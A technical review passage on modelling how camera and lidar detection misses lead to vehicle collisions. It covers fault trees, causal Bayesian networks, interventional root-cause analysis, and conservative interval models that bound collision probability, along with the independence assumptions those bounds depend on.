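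Current evidence better supports the claim that joint training hides the link between missed detections and unsafe decisions than the claim that it weakens that link. For the models tested in closed loop, better detection alone would have prevented few of the crashes. That result may not hold in fog or glare, which none of the closed-loop tests targeted. UniAD's tracker and planner depend on the same cameras and encoder, so if the images show too little of a car, it is missing from both the box list and the grid.

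## How can the chain from cause to collision be represented as a causal model?

A causal model is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from each cause to its direct effects, with a probability for every effect given its causes. Engineers can use such a model to estimate how often fog leads to a missed detection and which change to the system would prevent the most misses. Safety engineers have long used a simpler diagram, the fault tree, for this purpose.

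### Fault trees and ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a sensor that stops working. Another international standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. This subject is called the safety of the intended functionality. Adee (2023) explains the main terms of ISO 21448 in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance, such as a detector that copes badly with low contrast. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as fog, that activates the insufficiency and so leads to hazardous behaviour.

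ISO 21448 refers engineers to established methods for tracing such causes, including fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through its causes, which it joins with AND and OR gates. Gansch, Putze and colleagues, in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, draw one for an invented car with two sensors. The unwanted event is that the combined output of both sensors misses an object:

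- Sensor 1 has trouble with objects that are small (20% of them) or largely hidden (10%). At least one of these applies to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of objects. The sensor misses 5% of those, or 1.4% of all objects.
- Sensor 2 has trouble when traffic is dense (40% of the time) and the object is far away (30%). Both apply to 12% of objects. The sensor misses 7% of those, or 0.84% of all objects.
- The combined output misses an object only if both sensors do, which has a probability of 0.014 × 0.0084, or about 1 in 8,500.

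The last multiplication is correct only if the two sensors miss objects independently of each other. Suppose two other sensors each miss 1% of objects. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object in one case out of 10,000. But if all the misses happen in fog, which affects 5% of objects, and each sensor independently misses 20% of the objects there, both miss the same object with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or in one case out of 500. Each sensor still misses 1% on average, so the shared cause can't be detected from the separate averages.

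The basic events in a fault tree are also binary, so an engineer has to count a half-hidden pedestrian as either hidden or visible.

In a fault tree, the event "sensor 1 misses the object" also has no duration, yet in the stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues, one missed frame has no effect and fourteen can cause a crash. An engineer could define the event as "at least 14 misses in 55 frames", but would have to calculate its probability outside the tree, because a standard fault tree can't represent a second miss being more likely after a first.

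Adee raises two more objections to the traditional methods. Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers often use alongside fault trees, examines one failure at a time, but triggering conditions can cause harm in combination. Engineers also usually build the traditional models once, from expert judgement, but traffic keeps changing. For example, there were no e-scooters on the roads a decade before the thesis.

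### Bright images and better detection

A Bayesian network replaces the gates of a fault tree with tables. Each node is a variable with two or more states, and its table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete situation is the product of the entries that apply:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

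The network is causal if every arrow also points from a cause to its effect. Engineers can then calculate the result of an intervention, written do(X = x), which forces the variable X to take the value x. They delete the arrows leading into X, set X to x and leave the other variables' probability tables unchanged.

Gansch and colleagues begin with two variables, an object's luminance (how bright it appears to the camera) and whether the detector finds the object. Missed objects are more likely to be dark, but forcing the detector to miss an object would not darken it. Data alone can't show which variable causes the other, because the correlation is the same in both directions.

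Their next example adds the weather, which is called a confounder because it affects both luminance and detection. The table gives the share of objects that the detector misses. The last two columns are calculated from the example's probabilities, with sun 60% of the time, rain 30% and snow 10%.

| Luminance | Sun | Rain | Snow | All weather, luminance observed | All weather, luminance forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
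| Low | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In every kind of weather, the detector works best at medium luminance. But sunny days supply 82.5% of the high-luminance objects, and objects are easier to detect in the sun whatever their luminance. High luminance therefore has the lowest miss rate in the observed data and the highest when an engineer forces it. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the weather:

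observed: P(miss | high) = Σ P(miss | high, weather) × P(weather | high)

forced: P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(miss | high, weather) × P(weather)

Gansch and colleagues use these numbers to compare two ways of adjusting images before detection. Both brighten a tenth of the dark images to medium. The adjustment chosen from the correlation also brightens medium images and raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, which corresponds to brightening half of the medium images. The adjustment chosen from the intervention leaves medium images unchanged and darkens 40% of the bright ones to medium, which lowers the miss rate to 5.39%.

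These data are illustrative, not from a real perception system. The example also assumes that an image brightened by software is as easy to process as one that was bright to begin with, although brightening a dark image amplifies its noise. Engineers could also test an adjustment like this without a causal model, by running the detector on the same recordings with and without it. Causal calculations are more useful for conditions that engineers cannot control, such as weather and traffic.

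When researchers delete an object from a simulator's list of detections, they force a miss, written do(detected = no). Road recordings contain only misses that occur naturally. Detectors miss distant objects more often than close ones, so the share of natural misses that end in a crash probably understates the danger of missing an object just ahead.

### The two-sensor car as a network

Gansch and colleagues then rebuild their fault tree as a causal network. It has the same four conditions, but most of them now have three levels. New arrows run from traffic density and object size to occlusion, because other vehicles hide more objects in dense traffic and small objects are easier to hide. Dense traffic thus affects both sensors. The gates are also less strict, so the combined output misses one in 10,000 objects that only one sensor found and reports 5% of the objects that both sensors missed.

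The figures for the network are calculated from its published tables.

| | Fault tree | Causal network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 misses | 1.40% | 1.50% |
| Sensor 2 misses | 0.84% | 1.22% |
| Combined output misses | 1.18 in 10,000 | 1.86 in 10,000 |

The shared cause accounts for only about a seventh of the increase, and the rest comes from higher miss rates for the individual sensors. If the network's two sensors missed objects independently at the rates in the table, the combined output would still miss 1.76 in 10,000. Dense traffic raises sensor 1's miss rate only slightly, from 1.37% to 1.63%, but raises sensor 2's from 0.30% to 2.48%. Two sensors that both fail in fog would give a much larger difference.

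The network can also be used to measure how much each route contributes to a cause's effect. Forcing traffic from light to dense multiplies the combined miss rate by 9.6. Of this increase, 82% arises when the change reaches only sensor 2, and 2% when it reaches only sensor 1 through occlusion. The remaining 16% appears only when both routes act together, because the combined output normally misses an object only if both sensors miss it.

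Engineers often rank causes by how much the failure rate would fall if a cause never occurred. In the fault tree, removing dense traffic reduces the failure rate to zero, because sensor 2 then never misses anything. In the network, it reduces the rate by a factor of 3.6. For occlusion, the failure rate among objects that happen to be fully visible is lower than the rate among all objects by a factor of 2.49. Making every object fully visible would reduce the rate by a factor of only 1.97, because objects that are already fully visible also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic.

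### From fog to the brakes

That network ends at the missed detection. Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, connect a similar network to a simulated car. They work at Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the driving-software company Zenseact, and their model covers the camera alone. It follows the light from the object to the detector:

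1. The object starts with a certain contrast against its background. A black car in front of a black wall has very little.
2. Fog scatters the light, so contrast falls with distance. If fog reduces it to 5% at 100 metres and the decline is exponential, about 22% remains at 50 metres. Raindrops or spray on the lens, and scratches in it, reduce the contrast further.
3. The camera's sensor turns the light into digital values and adds noise, which is a particular problem in the dark.
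4. The model compares the remaining contrast with the noise. Detection typically fails if the ratio is below 3 and normally succeeds above 6. Contrast alone has similar limits, 10 and 30 on a normalised scale. Fei and colleagues take these values from experiments and rules of thumb.

Two other branches cover errors that are not always misses. Rain on the lens or hot air above the road blurs an object's edges, so the detector misjudges its size and distance. When one vehicle partly hides another in the image, non-maximum suppression may remove one of their boxes, and the model then replaces both vehicles with a single wider one.

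At every time step, the model takes the weather, the light and the true objects from the simulator and calculates the probability of each kind of error. A random draw determines which errors occur, and the driving software reacts to the altered object list in closed loop. Like black-box perception error models, this model needs no rendered camera images, but it also represents the cause of each error.

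Fei and colleagues ran three scenarios with a driver-assistance function and compared each with perfect sensing. In the first, the car approached a stationary vehicle in the dark. The vehicle dropped out of the object list several times, but the car braked almost exactly as it did with perfect sensing. In the second, the car followed a moving vehicle through fog and rain, with brief missed detections and a fluctuating distance estimate. Its speed hardly changed, but its acceleration oscillated. In the third, the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed another one in front of it. The model merged the two into one object that seemed closer than either, and the car braked unnecessarily.

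The model is not calibrated on real data, so the scenarios show what such errors could do, not how often they happen. The mild result in the dark may also be partly due to the method, because Fei and colleagues describe no link between the draws at successive time steps, and independent draws rarely produce long runs of misses. They conclude that realistic errors make simulation match physical tests better, but the paper does not compare the two.

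### A loop in a graph that allows none

A moving car's speed determines how close it gets to an obstacle, the distance affects whether the detector finds the obstacle, the detection affects braking, and braking changes the speed. A Bayesian network can't contain such a loop, because its product formula requires an ordering in which every variable comes after its causes.

The usual approach is to unroll the graph over time. Each variable has a separate copy for every time step, and the arrow from braking leads to the speed at the next step instead of the current one. Fei and colleagues avoid a long unrolled graph by applying the network one step at a time and using the simulator to move the car.

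In 2019, Jha and colleagues modeled a driving system as a network to find the computer faults that would do the most damage. The network contains three copies of the system at successive time steps, with arrows that follow the flow of data through the software. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus random noise, and the researchers fitted the weights to simulated drives with and without faults.

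For every moment of a drive, one study used the intervention do(f) to set one variable to a wrong value and calculated the car's next position and speed. It then compared the distance to the nearest object with the distance the car would need to stop. A fault was critical if the car had room to stop without the fault but not with it. In one example, another vehicle changed lanes in front of the car at highway speed and cut its spare distance from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment led to a crash.

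Testing all 98,400 possible faults in the simulator would have taken 615 days. The network selected 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous when the researchers injected them. All 460 fell within 68 of the 7,200 scenes. The 5,000 random faults that Jha and colleagues had injected earlier did no harm because under 1% of the scenes were sensitive enough.

The method suits sudden computer faults better than missed detections. The network represented one fault at a time, and its three copies cover only about a quarter of a second, whereas the 14 missed frames in the stopped-car example last 1.4 seconds. A longer network could cover that time, but it would also need a variable for how long the object has gone undetected, because the tracker's deletion rule depends on it.

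Engineers who extend the network in this way also have to decide why misses come in runs. They can draw an arrow from each miss to the next, or add a hidden variable, such as a car's dark paint, with an arrow to every frame. In the earlier illustration, the miss rate is 6.7% and the probability that another miss follows is 0.9. The hidden variable produces the same figures if 7.4% of cars are hard to detect and the detector misses these cars in 90% of frames and never misses the others. Both models then give 14 consecutive misses a probability of 1.7%, and they also agree on unbroken runs of any other length.

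The two models predict different results if a second sensor forces one detection in the middle of a run of misses. The chance of a miss in the next frame drops to 0.7% if each miss causes the next, but stays at 90% if the paint causes the misses. The paint model is better for a detector that processes each frame separately, because its last output cannot affect the next one. For a system such as UniAD, which carries information about each object from frame to frame, the causal model may need arrows both from the paint to each miss and from each miss to the next.

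### Finding the module that lost the object

Engineers can also intervene in the software itself after a failure. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to systems that combine several detectors. The method compares each module's recorded output with the true objects and lists the modules whose output was wrong. Many of these only passed on an error from an earlier module.

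One method finds the source of a missed detection by replacing a suspect module's output with the correct objects and replaying the scene. Where two branches of the software meet, it corrects one branch first. If the missing object reappears, the fault lies in that branch. Otherwise, the method rules that branch out. It then splits the remaining chain of modules in half and repeats the test. On faults that developers had reported for Autoware, this took an average of three interventions and less than five minutes.

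The results matched the known causes with an F1 score of 95.4%, compared with 75.0% for the best existing method. The F1 score combines the share of blamed modules that were at fault with the share of faulty modules that were blamed. If several branches miss the same object, correcting any one of them can restore it, so there are several right answers. Wang and colleagues scored each result against the closest right answer, which is the most favourable comparison. For the pipeline that combines camera and lidar, the score falls from 97% to 65% when they average over all the right answers, so the method is good at finding one repair but not at listing everything that went wrong.

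They also tested it on a real car running Autoware. The car failed to report a pedestrian 13 metres ahead in its lane, standing close to a parked car. Correcting the output of the module that clusters lidar points made the car report the pedestrian. Another case, on Apollo, involved two faults. The camera detector missed a pedestrian, but correcting it did not help because the module that combines the sensor data ignored the corrected detection. The system reported the pedestrian only after they corrected both.

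In one Autoware fault that was not a perception error, a simulated car stopped in front of an uphill ramp and stayed there, even though the object list was correct. The planner was also reading unfiltered lidar points and treated the ramp as an obstacle. A direct route from the lidar to the planner can protect against missed detections, but here it produced a false obstacle.

Changing one module at a time gives clearer answers than Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, which tested many changes at once. But the method needs the true objects, which a simulator supplies but a real car doesn't, so the researchers used recorded logs for driving on the road. The method also assumes that each fault it finds would be enough to cause the failure alone, so it can't handle faults that do harm only in combination. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they found no such faults among the Autoware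 reports.

### Where the arrows come from

Arrows between software modules are easy to justify. For example, if the tracker reads the detector's output, the detector can affect the tracker. Jha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both take their arrows from the software's structure. But the ramp case shows that a module may have an input its developers did not intend.

No wiring diagram shows how weather, traffic and the appearance of objects are causally connected. Fei and colleagues derive their arrows from technical specifications, failure analysis and physics. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data, because people are prone to bias when they guess probabilities. Adee's case study, on lidar detection of cars on a highway, also uses data to correct the experts' network. The first network linked missed detections to occlusion,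 reflection, weather and whether the car was only partly in view. Statistical tests on the recordings then indicated that traffic density was also relevant, so Adee added it to the network.

Engineers can also learn the arrows from data alone. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) derives a separate causal graph from each of 200 driving scenarios and reports that the graphs reproduce the recorded data accurately. This accuracy is limited evidence that the arrows are correct, because a graph with a reversed arrow can fit the same data just as well. The paper also uses refutation tests, which can expose a fragile estimate of an effect but can't rule out a cause that nobody recorded. In the brightness example, an engineer without weather data could not calculate the forced miss rates and would probably choose the harmful adjustment.

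Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, doubt that a single network for a whole vehicle is practical, because it is so hard to build and maintain. They propose separate estimates for each component, divided by situation, such as rain at night with little wind. Worst-case bounds are another way to avoid a complete causal model. In the approach of Herd and colleagues, each estimate also includes a measure of how much evidence supports it. With r failures in n trials and a constant W, usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome:

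belief in failure = r / (n + W)

uncertainty = W / (n + W)

The lidar detector that Salay and colleagues tested missed a stopped car in 3 of 67 frames in crowded scenes and in about 77 of 1,479 in normal ones. The formulas give similar beliefs in failure, 4.3% and 5.2%, but the uncertainty is 2.9% for the crowded scenes and 0.14% for the normal ones, which shows that crowded scenes need more recordings. Both uncertainties are still too low because the formulas treat successive frames of the same car as if they were separate trials.

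Herd and colleagues evaluate one component at a time and leave combinations to future work. When components are combined, the order of the calculation will matter. For the two sensors that fail only in fog, multiplying their miss rates within each situation and then averaging over the situations gives the correct result, 1 in 500, whereas averaging before multiplying gives 1 in 10,000.

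## How can over-approximating the detector's errors prove a bound on collisions?

Engineers can also limit the risk of a collision without knowing what causes the misses. They replace the detector with a simpler model that can do everything the detector can do, and possibly more. They then calculate how often the car would collide if this model made the worst errors it can make. The real car can't collide more often than that:

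P(collision of the real car) ≤ highest P(collision) in the simpler model

The simpler model is called an over-approximation, or a conservative abstraction. The inequality holds only if the model contains the detector's behaviour, so most of the work goes into showing that it does.

Engineers analyse a simple model of the detector's errors rather than the neural network itself because, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out, learned modules have no specification. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible camera image. The simple model may need only a few dozen miss rates, and a program called a probabilistic model checker can work through every sequence of misses and detections that it allows.

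### One estimated miss rate per distance

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector gives each label to each kind of object. They use it to build a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state holds the car's position and speed. For each state and each label the detector might report, they look up what the controller would do and add the label's probability to the probability of the resulting move.

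Suppose the detector labels a pedestrian correctly 90% of the time, as another object 6% of the time, and misses the pedestrian 4% of the time. If the controller slows only for pedestrians, the car slows with probability 0.9 and keeps its speed with probability 0.1. The probability of a whole sequence of moves is the product of the separate probabilities. In one example, the car must stop beside a pedestrian but must not stop when there is none. The detector with the highest recall was not always the best at meeting both requirements.

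*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) uses a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances, because the miss rate depends strongly on distance. It also proposes counting whether the detector found any pedestrian in a range, because a car needs to detect only one member of a group to stop for all of them. On nuScenes recordings with an off-the-shelf detector, these changes gave less pessimistic results than the usual matrix.

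*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) models the system's motion more cautiously, by including every movement the real system can make, but it still draws perception errors from a single estimated distribution.

A single estimate of the miss rate can be too low because it comes from limited data, such as the few crowded frames in the stopped-car safety case. An average also hides how the miss rate changes with distance. If a detector misses 20% of cars at 30 metres and 40% at 40 metres, one rate of about 30% for the whole range is too low at the far end, where a fast car may already need to brake.

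### Turning a miss rate into an interval

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, correct for both problems. They consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a detector that either finds the obstacle or misses it at each time step. They build the detector's model in three steps:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate the share of frames in each bin in which the detector found the obstacle.
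2. They replace each share with a confidence interval from *low* to *high*. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. With N bins and an accepted error probability α for the whole model, each interval has a confidence level of 1 − α/N. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most N × α/N = α.
3. They widen each interval, because it covers only the average rate in the bin. To do this, they fit a smooth S-shaped curve, a logistic regression LR(x), to all the data and measure how much it changes within the bin:

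δ = highest LR(x) in the bin − lowest LR(x) in the bin

final interval = [low − δ, high + δ]

The table applies this to three neighbouring bins with invented miss rates. Each bin contains 4,300 frames. The accepted error probability for the whole model is 5%, so each interval has a confidence level of 98.3%.

| Bin | Measured miss rate | Top of the confidence interval | Added for change within the bin | Worst-case miss rate |
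|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 22.5% | 24.1% | 15.9 points | 40% |
| Middle | 10.0% | 11.2% | 8.8 points | 20% |
| Near | 4.5% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 10% |

Most of the increase comes from the widening, which depends on the size of the bins. Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on an artificial detector whose detection rate at a distance of x metres is 1 / (1 + e^(0.1 × (x − 35))). This rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres, so a single bin covering those distances needs a widening of 24 percentage points in each direction. A bin from 35 to 36 metres needs only 2.5 points. But the narrow bin contains about a tenth as many frames, which makes its confidence interval about three times as wide. Narrow bins also give the model more states, so it takes longer to check.

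### The worst case over a whole approach

The detector's model then has to be joined to a model of the car. At each time step of length τ, the distance d and the speed v change with the braking b:

new d = d − τ × v

new v = v − τ × b

The controller calculates the time to collision and a warning index, which is the distance left after braking divided by the distance the car covers in two seconds. It brakes fully if both fall below their thresholds and lightly if only one does. If the detector misses the obstacle, the controller doesn't brake during that step. A run counts as a collision if the car comes within 5 metres of the obstacle.

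Distance and speed vary continuously, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide them into small boxes. Suppose the car is between 40 and 41 metres away and travelling at 19 to 20 m/s. After a tenth of a second without braking, it is between 38.0 and 39.1 metres away. That range overlaps two one-metre boxes, so to be cautious the model also has to allow a move into either.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which some moves are open choices and each probability is known only to lie in an interval. The worst-case collision probability V of a state comes from the states that can follow it. With m as the miss rate:

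V(state) = highest possible value of m × V(next state after a miss) + (1 − m) × V(next state after a detection)

Here m can take any value in the bin's interval, and each next state can be any box the car could reach. V is 1 if the car collides and 0 if it stops in time. The model checker repeats the calculation until it has a value for the starting state.

In a simplified version of the three-bin example, the car has one chance to detect the obstacle in each bin and avoids it if any detection succeeds. The worst-case collision probability is then 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008. The measured miss rates give 0.225 × 0.1 × 0.045, or about 0.001, so the bound is about eight times the direct estimate.

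### What the theorem guarantees

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the real system's probability of avoiding a collision lies between the model's lowest and highest values. The proof compares the real system with the model one step at a time. From any position, the real car can move to only two places, one after a detection and one after a miss. If the interval for that bin contains the true detection rate, and the model of the car allows both moves, then the model can reproduce the step exactly. If this holds at every step, the model can reproduce the whole approach, so its worst case is at least as bad as the real system's. The last line of the printed proof adds up the wrong quantities, but the calculation with α/N given above gives the stated result.

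The probability 1 − α reflects the randomness in which data are recorded. If engineers chose α = 5% and repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh recordings, at least 95% of the resulting models would contain the real system. This doesn't mean that 95% of drives are safe.

The theorem assumes that, in every bin, δ is at least as large as the true difference between the highest and lowest detection rates. Nobody can check this directly, because the true rates are unknown. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall with distance, so if a detector has a weak spot at one distance, for example where a shadow always falls across the road, the curve doesn't show the dip and δ is too small. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their tests, and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work.

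The confidence intervals also require independent trials, but successive frames are not independent. The recordings for the YOLO11 test below contain about 181,000 frames from 500 approaches, or about nine frames per approach in each five-metre bin. If those nine frames always had the same result, a bin would contain 500 independent trials instead of 4,300, and the top of the interval for the middle bin in the table would be 13.8% instead of 11.2%.

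### Tests with an artificial detector and with YOLO11

The artificial detector made it possible to compare each method with a known truth. The car started at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle, where the detection rate is only 18%. Cleaveland and colleagues then replaced the artificial detector with a version of YOLO11, a widely used neural network, in the driving simulator CARLA. They estimated its detection rates from 500 approaches to a red Toyota Prius at a constant 6 m/s. In 500 separate runs with emergency braking, again from 50 metres and 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times, so the true collision rate was probably between 62 and 70%.

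The table shows when the range of safety probabilities from each method contained the true value.

| Model of the detector | Artificial detector | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | At every bin width | At every bin width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Single estimated rate per bin | Similar to the row above, with narrower ranges | Never |
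| Confidence interval of the logistic curve alone | Almost the same as with the true rates | Not with small bins |

The single estimated rate, Badithela and colleagues' approach, failed on the real network, YOLO11, at every bin width. The logistic curve did well on the artificial detector because that detector follows a logistic curve exactly. It failed on YOLO11 with small bins, so YOLO11's detection rate doesn't follow such a curve closely. This is a reason for caution about the full method too, because its widening comes from the same kind of curve.

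With the artificial detector, the range still contained the true value when Cleaveland and colleagues applied only 70% of the widening. This is probably because the average rate usually lies near the middle of a bin's range, where half of the widening on each side would be enough. The proof needs the full widening because the average could lie at one end.

These tests give little evidence of how accurate the bound would be for a car that anyone would put on the road. A system that crashes in two-thirds of its runs is useful for checking whether a range contains the true collision rate, but for a real car the bound must distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion. At such low rates, the result depends on long sequences of missed detections, which the method represents poorly.

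### An obstacle that stays hidden

The proof assigns each position of the car a single detection probability, regardless of what the detector did earlier. This amounts to assuming that misses are independent once the distance is known.

Suppose that in 1% of approaches something hides the obstacle from the detector the whole time, such as dark paint. Suppose also that the overall miss rates in the three bins are still 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. In the other 99% of approaches, the miss rates must then be slightly lower, at 0.39/0.99, 0.19/0.99 and 0.09/0.99. The probability of missing the obstacle in all three bins is:

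0.01 + 0.99 × (0.39/0.99) × (0.19/0.99) × (0.09/0.99) ≈ 0.017

This is twice the supposed upper bound of 0.008, although every miss rate lies within its interval. The bound fails even if the true miss rates equal the measured ones (22.5%, 10% and 4.5%), for which the same calculation gives about 0.011. More chances to detect the obstacle make the problem worse. Three more, each with a worst-case miss rate of 0.1, would lower the bound to 8 in a million, while the true figure would stay at about 1 in 100.

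The bound still holds if misses depend on one another to some extent, because the model checker may choose a different miss rate from each interval at every step. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) interpret their own interval model the same way in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, so their guarantee doesn't depend on one error rate staying fixed throughout a drive. However, the miss rate has to stay inside the interval after any possible history. In the example, the detector misses 10% of obstacles in the near bin but 20% of those it has already missed twice, and the rate is 100% for an obstacle that it never finds.

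The earlier *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) included some memory in its braking model by estimating a separate detection rate for each ten-metre bin and each combination of the last three results. It used single estimates without confidence intervals, whereas the 2025 method has intervals but no memory. Combining the two seems possible. Over 200 metres, 20 bins and 8 histories would require 160 rates instead of 20. Each rate would need a stricter confidence level, but this would widen the intervals by only about a fifth. The larger problem would be too little data for some histories, because a detector rarely misses an obstacle three times in a row at close range.

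A model that remembers only the last three results also can't fully represent a persistent cause of misses. For example, a detector might never find 1% of obstacles and miss the others independently in 10% of frames. The table gives the probability of 14 misses in a row, the number in the stopped-car safety case, according to models given the exact rates.

| Model | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
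|---|---|
| No memory | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Memory of the last three results | 0.4% |
| True value | 1.0% |

Memory removes nearly all of the error here, but the result is still less than half of the true value. The model treats all obstacles that the detector has missed three times as the same, though about 9% of them are ordinary ones that the detector may soon find.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models how long an overlooked hazard stays overlooked before a late detection or an accident. This time is random, averaging 0.8 seconds in fast driving on open roads and 2.9 seconds in slow driving at intersections. These are again single estimates, so the model is not guaranteed to contain the real system's behavior.

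The simplest repair is a separate calculation for hidden obstacles, as Salay and colleagues proposed for unusual cars. In the three-bin example, adding their share to the bound gives 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.018, which is above the true value of 0.017. Engineers would again need tests on many different obstacles to show that the share is no higher than 1%. The 500 approaches in CARLA can't show this because they all used the same red car.

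### Assuming that farther and slower are safer

The boxes for distance and speed create many open choices, which take a long time to check. The 2021 paper reduces their number by assuming that a car is never safer when it is closer to the obstacle or moving faster. If a box can lead to two others, and one is farther away and no faster than the other, the model drops the move to it and keeps the more dangerous one. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the worst-case probability if the assumption is true.

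A car isn't always safer when it starts farther from the obstacle or moves more slowly. In one of their counterexamples, a car moves at 11 m/s, brakes at 10 m/s², and has one chance per second to detect the obstacle. It has a 35% chance of detecting the obstacle at 13 metres and a 30% chance at 14 metres. The car stays safe 31.5% of the time when it starts from 13 metres but only 29.6% of the time from 14 metres, because the extra metre makes the crucial first detection less likely. In another, the controller brakes harder at close range, so a car that starts at 9 m/s reaches the strong braking sooner and is safe more often (50%) than one that starts at 8 m/s (34%).

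The authors compared the full and reduced models on a case small enough to check completely, with a car 9 metres away at 1.2 m/s. The worst-case collision probability was 1.4% in the full model and 1.0% in the reduced one, so the bound that should have been safe was more than a quarter too low. The assumption held in every case for 15 of the 17 pairs of states that the reduction relied on. It failed for the other two, which probably lay close to the distances or speeds at which the controller changes its braking.

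On larger models, the reduction made checking about ten times faster, and the results stayed cautious. The car crashed in 20 of 300 simulated runs from 160 metres at 20 m/s, and the reduced model gave a lower probability of safety than these runs did. The assumption also helps when engineers only sample the open choices. From 160 metres and 18 m/s, ten samples from the full model took 608 seconds and gave a safety probability of 0.966, while one sample from the reduced model took 12 seconds and gave 0.846. The reduced model's estimate is lower because it contains mostly bad combinations of choices, and random samples from the full model rarely include the worst one. These results are evidence that the reduction works well in practice, but it does not prove a bound, because the model under study contains a counterexample to the assumption.

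### Error sets instead of probabilities

For each true state, a perception contract gives a set of outputs that the perception system may produce, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Cleaveland and colleagues cite an abstraction of this kind by Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues, which encloses the perception output in sets built from piecewise linear functions. According to *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), researchers have constructed contracts automatically from data and used them to verify several vision-based lane-keeping systems.

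Suppose a contract guarantees that the reported distance to an obstacle is within 10% of the true distance. If the system reports 50 metres, the obstacle is at least 45 metres away. A controller that brakes for an obstacle 45 metres away is safe for every error the contract allows, however often the errors occur and whether or not they are independent.

A missed detection is harder to fit into a contract because the detector either finds the object or doesn't. If the contract allows a miss at every distance, the worst case is a car that never brakes, and the proof fails. A useful contract has to rule out misses at some distances. For a car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², ruling out misses within 40 metres would be just enough. The car needs 33.3 metres to brake, which leaves a third of a second before it must start braking. The proof would then rule out a collision, but a single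 miss at 39 metres would break the contract.

A contract on sequences would be more realistic. For example, it could allow any pattern with at most eight misses in a row, the most that the tracker in the stopped-car safety case can bridge. Such a contract doesn't depend on what causes the misses, so a persistent cause can't invalidate the calculation without violating the contract, and engineers could look for violations in recordings.

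When a contract fails, engineers can restrict the conditions under which it has to hold. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, developed an algorithm that refines a contract using data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. The analysis identifies the states and environments in which the aircraft can touch down safely, and can also find conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. For a car, this would give a list of the weather and light conditions in which the proof applies, but the list is only useful if the car can recognise when it has left those conditions.

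An inverse contract starts from the reported value and bounds its error, so the controller can allow for that error while driving. This works for a badly measured distance but not for a missed object, which has no reported value.

### Larger boxes

Enlarged bounding boxes have the same limitation. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, consider a camera detector whose box covers only part of a pedestrian, so that a planner may treat the uncovered part as free space. They measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to cover the whole pedestrian, then enlarge every box the detector produces by the largest factor found for each dimension. In their example the boxes become 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

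They then tried to prove, with a program that checks logical deductions, that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian. Their first version had two premises: the detector behaves on the road as it does on the training data, and the enlarged boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in those data. The proof failed because it also needed the premise that each label encloses the actual pedestrian, and the rule that if one box covers a second and the second covers a third, the first covers the third. An informal argument could easily have overlooked the premise about the labels. The premise about the road is by far the strongest. Cheng and colleagues call it extreme and adopt it only to keep the example simple.

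The method handles pedestrians whom the detector has found but located imprecisely. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge. The formal version would at least expose this problem, because one missed pedestrian in the training data makes the coverage premise false, whatever the enlargement factors.

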